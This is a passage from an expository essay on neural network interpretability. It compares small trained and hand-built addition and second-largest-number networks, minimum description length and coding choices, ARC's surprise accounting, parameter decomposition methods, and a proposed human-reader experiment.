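The learned weights of Zarechnev's network are not round numbers, but those in the published account are not extreme, with the largest at 14.92. At least some of the weights do not need to be precise. An earlier version learned its own position encoding, with a radius of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17. Zarechnev fixed these at 3.5 and 0.15 and retrained the other weights, and the network still reached 100%.

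The last step, from 67 parameters to 57, shows how counting distinct values can make a network harder to read. One set of ten weights now prepares the digits for attention, passes the carry neurons' results back to the rest of the network, and turns the final result into a choice of digit. Explaining any one of these weights means describing all three jobs. The 67-parameter network used a separate set of ten weights to pass back the carry results, so its weights are easier to explain one at a time. The 10-parameter record on AdderBoard relied on similar savings, with a scalar that serves two roles and a gate whose value follows from another by an algebraic identity.

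Zarechnev compared the trained network with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and concluded that training needs about 1.4 times as many. Ganesan's network has only five parameters, which raises the ratio to more than 11. Part of the gap comes from normalisation weights and soft thresholds that training needed. Another part arises because a designer can choose a cosine or a period of 11 to suit addition, while training can only adjust the weights of a fixed architecture.

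### A trained network that adds by analogue signal

Training can also produce a method that a human designer would be unlikely to choose. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023), the programmer Casey Primozic describes a network that adds two eight-bit binary numbers and drops any overflow. It has 422 parameters and 30 neurons in three layers. Primozic expected it to learn logic gates that pass a carry from one bit to the next, as in a computer chip, and thought this might take eight layers.

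The network instead converts the bits into one graded quantity, as a digital-to-analogue converter does. In a typical first-layer neuron, the weights double from each bit to the next, for example 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and matching bits of the two numbers have the same weight. This makes the neuron's total proportional to the sum of the two numbers, or of their lower bits. The neuron then applies a function shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, so its output rises and falls as the sum increases. The periods of these waves match the regular intervals at which binary digits switch between 0 and 1 as a number counts up. The later layers combine the waves and saturate the results to −1 or 1.

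This is the same basic idea as Litzenberger's, with powers of two instead of ten, but it needs far less precision because two eight-bit numbers have only 511 possible sums. In one neuron, successive weights are 0.194, 0.390 and 0.726. Exact doubling from the first weight would give 0.388 and 0.777. The network answered correctly even though the third weight was more than 6% off.

Primozic could not see any of this in the original weights. Many of them were close to round values such as 0, 1, 0.5 and −0.25, so he moved those weights to the round values during training and let the others adjust. The doubling pattern became visible only after he had done this several times. The network had 422 parameters throughout.

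## Whether the shortest network is the easiest to read

Rounding the weights of Primozic's adder kept all 422 parameters but shortened the network's description, because 0.5 and −0.25 take fewer bits than long decimals. Supporters of description length expect shorter networks to be easier to analyse in general. The correct Dyck-1 network in Abudy and colleagues' experiments takes 113 bits to write down, so it can contain at most 113 bits of arbitrary detail. A reader has few units to follow and no long decimals to interpret. Lan and colleagues could prove from the weights that most of their shortest networks were correct.

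Sceptics point out that some programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task, and hardly anyone else can read the results. Making a program very short often means using one part for several purposes, as when Zarechnev's adder went from 67 parameters to 57. A short rule can also behave in ways that are hard to foresee. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* mentions the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a one-sentence rule: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb to 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. Mathematicians tried for decades to prove that every starting number reaches 1, without success.

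A short description limits how much there is to read, but working out what it does can still take a long time. The Collatz rule is simple to follow, but reading it gives no quicker way to find out that 27 eventually reaches 1 than carrying out all 111 steps. The shortest network may also leave out part of the real rule, as two of Abudy and colleagues' networks did after being shrunk with MDL.

### The code decides what is short

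Suppose a code writes each weight as a formula, using an alphabet of 16 symbols: the ten digits, a minus sign, a division sign, a square root, ln, π and an end marker. There are 16 symbols, so each takes 4 bits. The table compares this formula code with the fraction code of Lan and colleagues.

| Weight | Fraction code | Formula code |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 19 bits | 16 bits |
| 1/10 | 13 bits | 20 bits |
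| 0.02234 = 1117/50,000 | 57 bits | 44 bits |
| ln 10, to about 11 digits | 73 bits | 16 bits |

The decay rate in Litzenberger's 36-parameter adder, ln 10, has the longest fraction code in the table, but its formula code is as short as the one for 127. Both coding schemes are valid, and they differ in which numbers their designers chose to give short codes.

The designer also has to decide which functions a unit can apply. Lan and colleagues' hand-built network for Dyck-2 stores open brackets as base-3 digits of one value, so it has to round down and take remainders after dividing by 3. These steps add few bits only if the code includes them as ready-made units. With only ReLUs and hard steps, a network could extract the digits one at a time, as He and Papakonstantinou's lookup networks do. For ten open brackets, that takes about 20 comparisons, each needing a unit that adds at least 40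 bits, so the total is at least 800 bits. The hand-built network was only 693 bits shorter than the best network the search found, so without the ready-made units, MDL would probably have ranked the correct network second.

More data might eventually have put the correct network back in first place. But two networks that behave identically encode the data in the same number of bits, however much data there is, so MDL ranks them only by the number of bits needed to encode each network.

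Kolmogorov complexity rests on a theorem that any two universal codes (codes that can describe anything a computer can compute) agree up to a constant, which seems to make the choice of code harmless. If a translator from code A to code B takes c bits, and one in the other direction takes c′ bits, then for any network N

length in B ≤ length in A + c

length in A ≤ length in B + c′

A network that is shorter than another in code A is therefore certain to be shorter in code B only if the difference is more than c + c′ bits. If each translator takes 1,000 bits, the difference must exceed 2,000. But the longest of Abudy and colleagues' hand-built networks takes only 967 bits, so the theorem would allow the two codes to rank such networks in opposite orders. The translators' length stops mattering only when the descriptions are much longer. The fraction code is not even universal, since it cannot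 describe ln 10 exactly in any number of bits.

Readability also depends on what the reader already knows. The number 2.302585093 looks like ten arbitrary digits unless the reader recognises it as the natural logarithm of 10. A short description is more likely to be readable if the code assigns short strings to numbers and functions its readers know, so choosing a code involves guessing who the readers are.

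### Finding the second-largest number

The networks in *AlgZoo* suggest roughly how small a network must be before people can explain it. They are recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple task. As of January 2026, the largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest its researchers had seriously studied had 432, and they had not fully understood it.

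Both networks read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. For 0.3, 1.7, −0.4, 0.9, the answer is position 4. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d weights from the input, d² between neurons and n · d to the output scores. With 16 neurons and 10 numbers, that makes 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights.

The five neurons that ARC can describe track maximums. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how far the latest number exceeds it, if it does. For the list 3, 1, 5, they end at 3 and 2, which add up to the new maximum of 5. In both neurons, a maximum below zero counts as zero. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold a similar gap, but neuron 6 leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last.

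Ignoring one number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum falls to 5 without the 9 but stays at 9 without the 3 or the 5. The change shows where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is.

ARC's researchers extended this pattern to all ten positions and built a network by hand. It is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But it has 22 neurons instead of 16, and 726 weights (including any zeros) instead of 432, so a strong enough penalty on neurons would favour the trained network, which is much harder to explain. Description length might favour the hand-built network. If its weights are all as simple as +1 or −1, they take about 5,100 bits in the fraction code, while the trained weights take 13,800 bits in float32. The trained weights could probably be stored less precisely,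 though, which would narrow or reverse the gap.

### What ARC accepts as an explanation

ARC wants an explanation to give a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy made from its weights instead of by sampling. A crude one for the ten-number task would be 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from.

ARC compares such estimates with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, a test on 1,000 random lists typically misses that figure by about 0.7 percentage points, and a test on 10,000 by about 0.2. A good explanation should do at least as well. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimates' squared errors over many altered networks.

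ARC's stricter standard is surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. The surprise of an event is the number of bits needed to encode it, −log₂ p if its probability is p. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true/false inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs and feed a final OR gate. The table shows how the total falls as the explanation includes more of the circuit's structure.

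| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all these patterns, the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so the circuit computes "X or not X", which is always true. Writing down the whole circuit would take about 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT could go. The explanation is half as long because it does not matter what the top half computes. So a network's explanation can be much shorter than its description. Supporters of short networks are right about this case too, since the shortest circuit with the same behaviour is a constant TRUE.

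For the ten-weight network that compares two numbers, ARC's explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four regions of the input space accounts for 4. The other 22 come from two regions, 11 bits each, where the coefficients on x₀ and x₁ match to about one part in 2,048. Such a close match makes an explanation longer, unless the explanation also gives a reason for it.

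ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the network, with both measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of selection. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible for training the ten-weight network. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A network can therefore be fully understood in ARC's sense and still be unreadable.

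The explanation of the ten-weight network goes through its regions one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method stops working very soon. For the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. They also built by hand a version that is 99.99% accurate.

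### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

Readers on the discussion forum LessWrong analysed the larger network. Keane found that it is always right if every input except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. Deleting almost any part of the network makes it much less accurate. In Keane's account, the neurons' values move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. Another signal, about a quarter as strong, shows whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Another reader found that four of the neurons closely follow a linear formula based on the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared.

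Keane called this account lengthy and said it involved some hand-waving. A later version works out which ReLUs are active at each step, so the remaining steps combine into a single linear formula. But the formula is different for each ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and ten positions give 90 such pairs. Keane had not yet turned this into the accuracy estimate that ARC asks for.

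ARC is betting that explaining an interesting behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that a search like gradient descent could find explanations too. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director puts the chance that this is true below 50%. The 432-parameter network is some evidence against it, because training such a network takes very little computing, while explaining it has taken people far more effort.

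### Measuring the explanation instead of the network

If a long network can have a short explanation, it may be better to minimise the length of the explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a trained network as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of other lists, called components. It is designed to find simple components and to use as few of them as possible on any one input.

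They measure simplicity by rank. A weight matrix of rank 1 responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output, and a matrix of rank 2 is a sum of two such matrices. The ideal objective is the number of bits needed to describe what the network uses on one input:

bits = k · log₂ C + α · r

Here C is the total number of components, k is how many the network uses for the input, r is their combined rank, and α is the number of bits per unit of rank. Neither k nor r changes smoothly, so APD minimises an approximation of this.

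The choice of code matters here as well, because the number of parts in the explanation depends partly on α, a constant that the researcher chooses. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and two rank-1 components are active equally often. Merging them shortens the average description if they are active together for more than 2α/(10 + 2α) of the time that each is active. That threshold is 17% if α is 1 and 76% if α is 16. If α is 0, everything merges into one component, which is the original network.

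Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose parts they already knew. One network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function can't have its own neuron. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also computed part of another function. In a simpler network that compresses 40 features into ten numbers, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7% too small.

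APD needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the whole network, and it works only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces. Small helper networks predict how far each piece can shrink on a given input without changing the output. Training shrinks the pieces by random amounts within those limits and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty trains the helpers to mark as many pieces as possible as unnecessary. The method recovered the known parts of all the networks from the APD study and of two harder ones.

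The random amounts prevent the method from using a separate piece for every training example. It could do that if it only had to delete all the unnecessary pieces together, and the explanation would then be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. Such pieces would spoil the output as soon as some of the supposedly unnecessary ones stayed on.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this test harder by searching for the most damaging combinations. They decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. Their method had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The number used hardly changed when they made between half and four times as many pieces available, so it probably reflects something about the model. Many pieces had clear roles, such as responding to "and", "or"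 and "but". The researchers also rewrote a single piece by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had chosen the task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

The resulting explanation is still long. Naming 205 of 10,000 pieces at 13.3 bits each takes about 2,700 bits per token, not counting any description of what the pieces do. It is also incomplete. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations could still find changes that wrecked the output while affecting only pieces the method had marked as unnecessary.

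Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three studies, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that people most prefer the shortest and simplest explanation. He called rank a fairly reasonable measure of simplicity but said the team was not fully happy with it. Bushnaq and colleagues say they still lack a principled, general measure of how simple a piece is. They also point out that a short list of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. Two pieces can each be simple and still interact in a complicated way when they feed the same neurons.

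### A test with human readers

Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to check whether their pieces were readable. They showed it several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The earlier tests of readability also used language models or stand-ins such as edge counts. None of these studies asked people to read networks selected by different measures and then predict what the networks would do.

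Such an experiment would take fairly few resources with networks of this size. Researchers could choose a few small tasks, such as matching brackets or finding the second-largest of three numbers, and run the same genetic search with a penalty on L0, neurons, L1, L2, precision or description length. Each penalty would produce perhaps ten networks per task, all with the same accuracy, say 98%. Hand-built networks altered to reach the same accuracy would show how well readers can understand weights that a person designed. Two versions of the description-length networks, one using fractions and the other using formulas, would show how much the code affects readability.

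Readers should all see the weights in the same format, without knowing which penalty produced the network. They also need a reason to read the weights, because someone who guesses that a network finds the second-largest number can predict 98% of its answers without reading them. Half of the test inputs should therefore be ones the network gets wrong, and some should be longer than any in its training data. A control group that sees only examples of the network's behaviour would show how much seeing the weights helps.

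A patient reader could also calculate every answer by hand without understanding the network. To prevent this, one person could study the weights and write a rule of at most a page, and another could use the rule to predict the network's answers without seeing the network. The score would be the share of correct predictions, along with the time taken to write the rule. Distinguishing a family of networks that scores 80% from one that scores 70% takes about 300 independent predictions per family. In practice it takes more, because predictions about the same network tend to be right or wrong together.

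If readers did best with the networks that have the shortest descriptions under both codes, that would be good evidence for the supporters of description length. If a different family won under each code, the choice of code would matter more than shortness. The sceptics predict that readers would do better with somewhat longer networks. Researchers could test this directly by including networks of several lengths that compute the same function.
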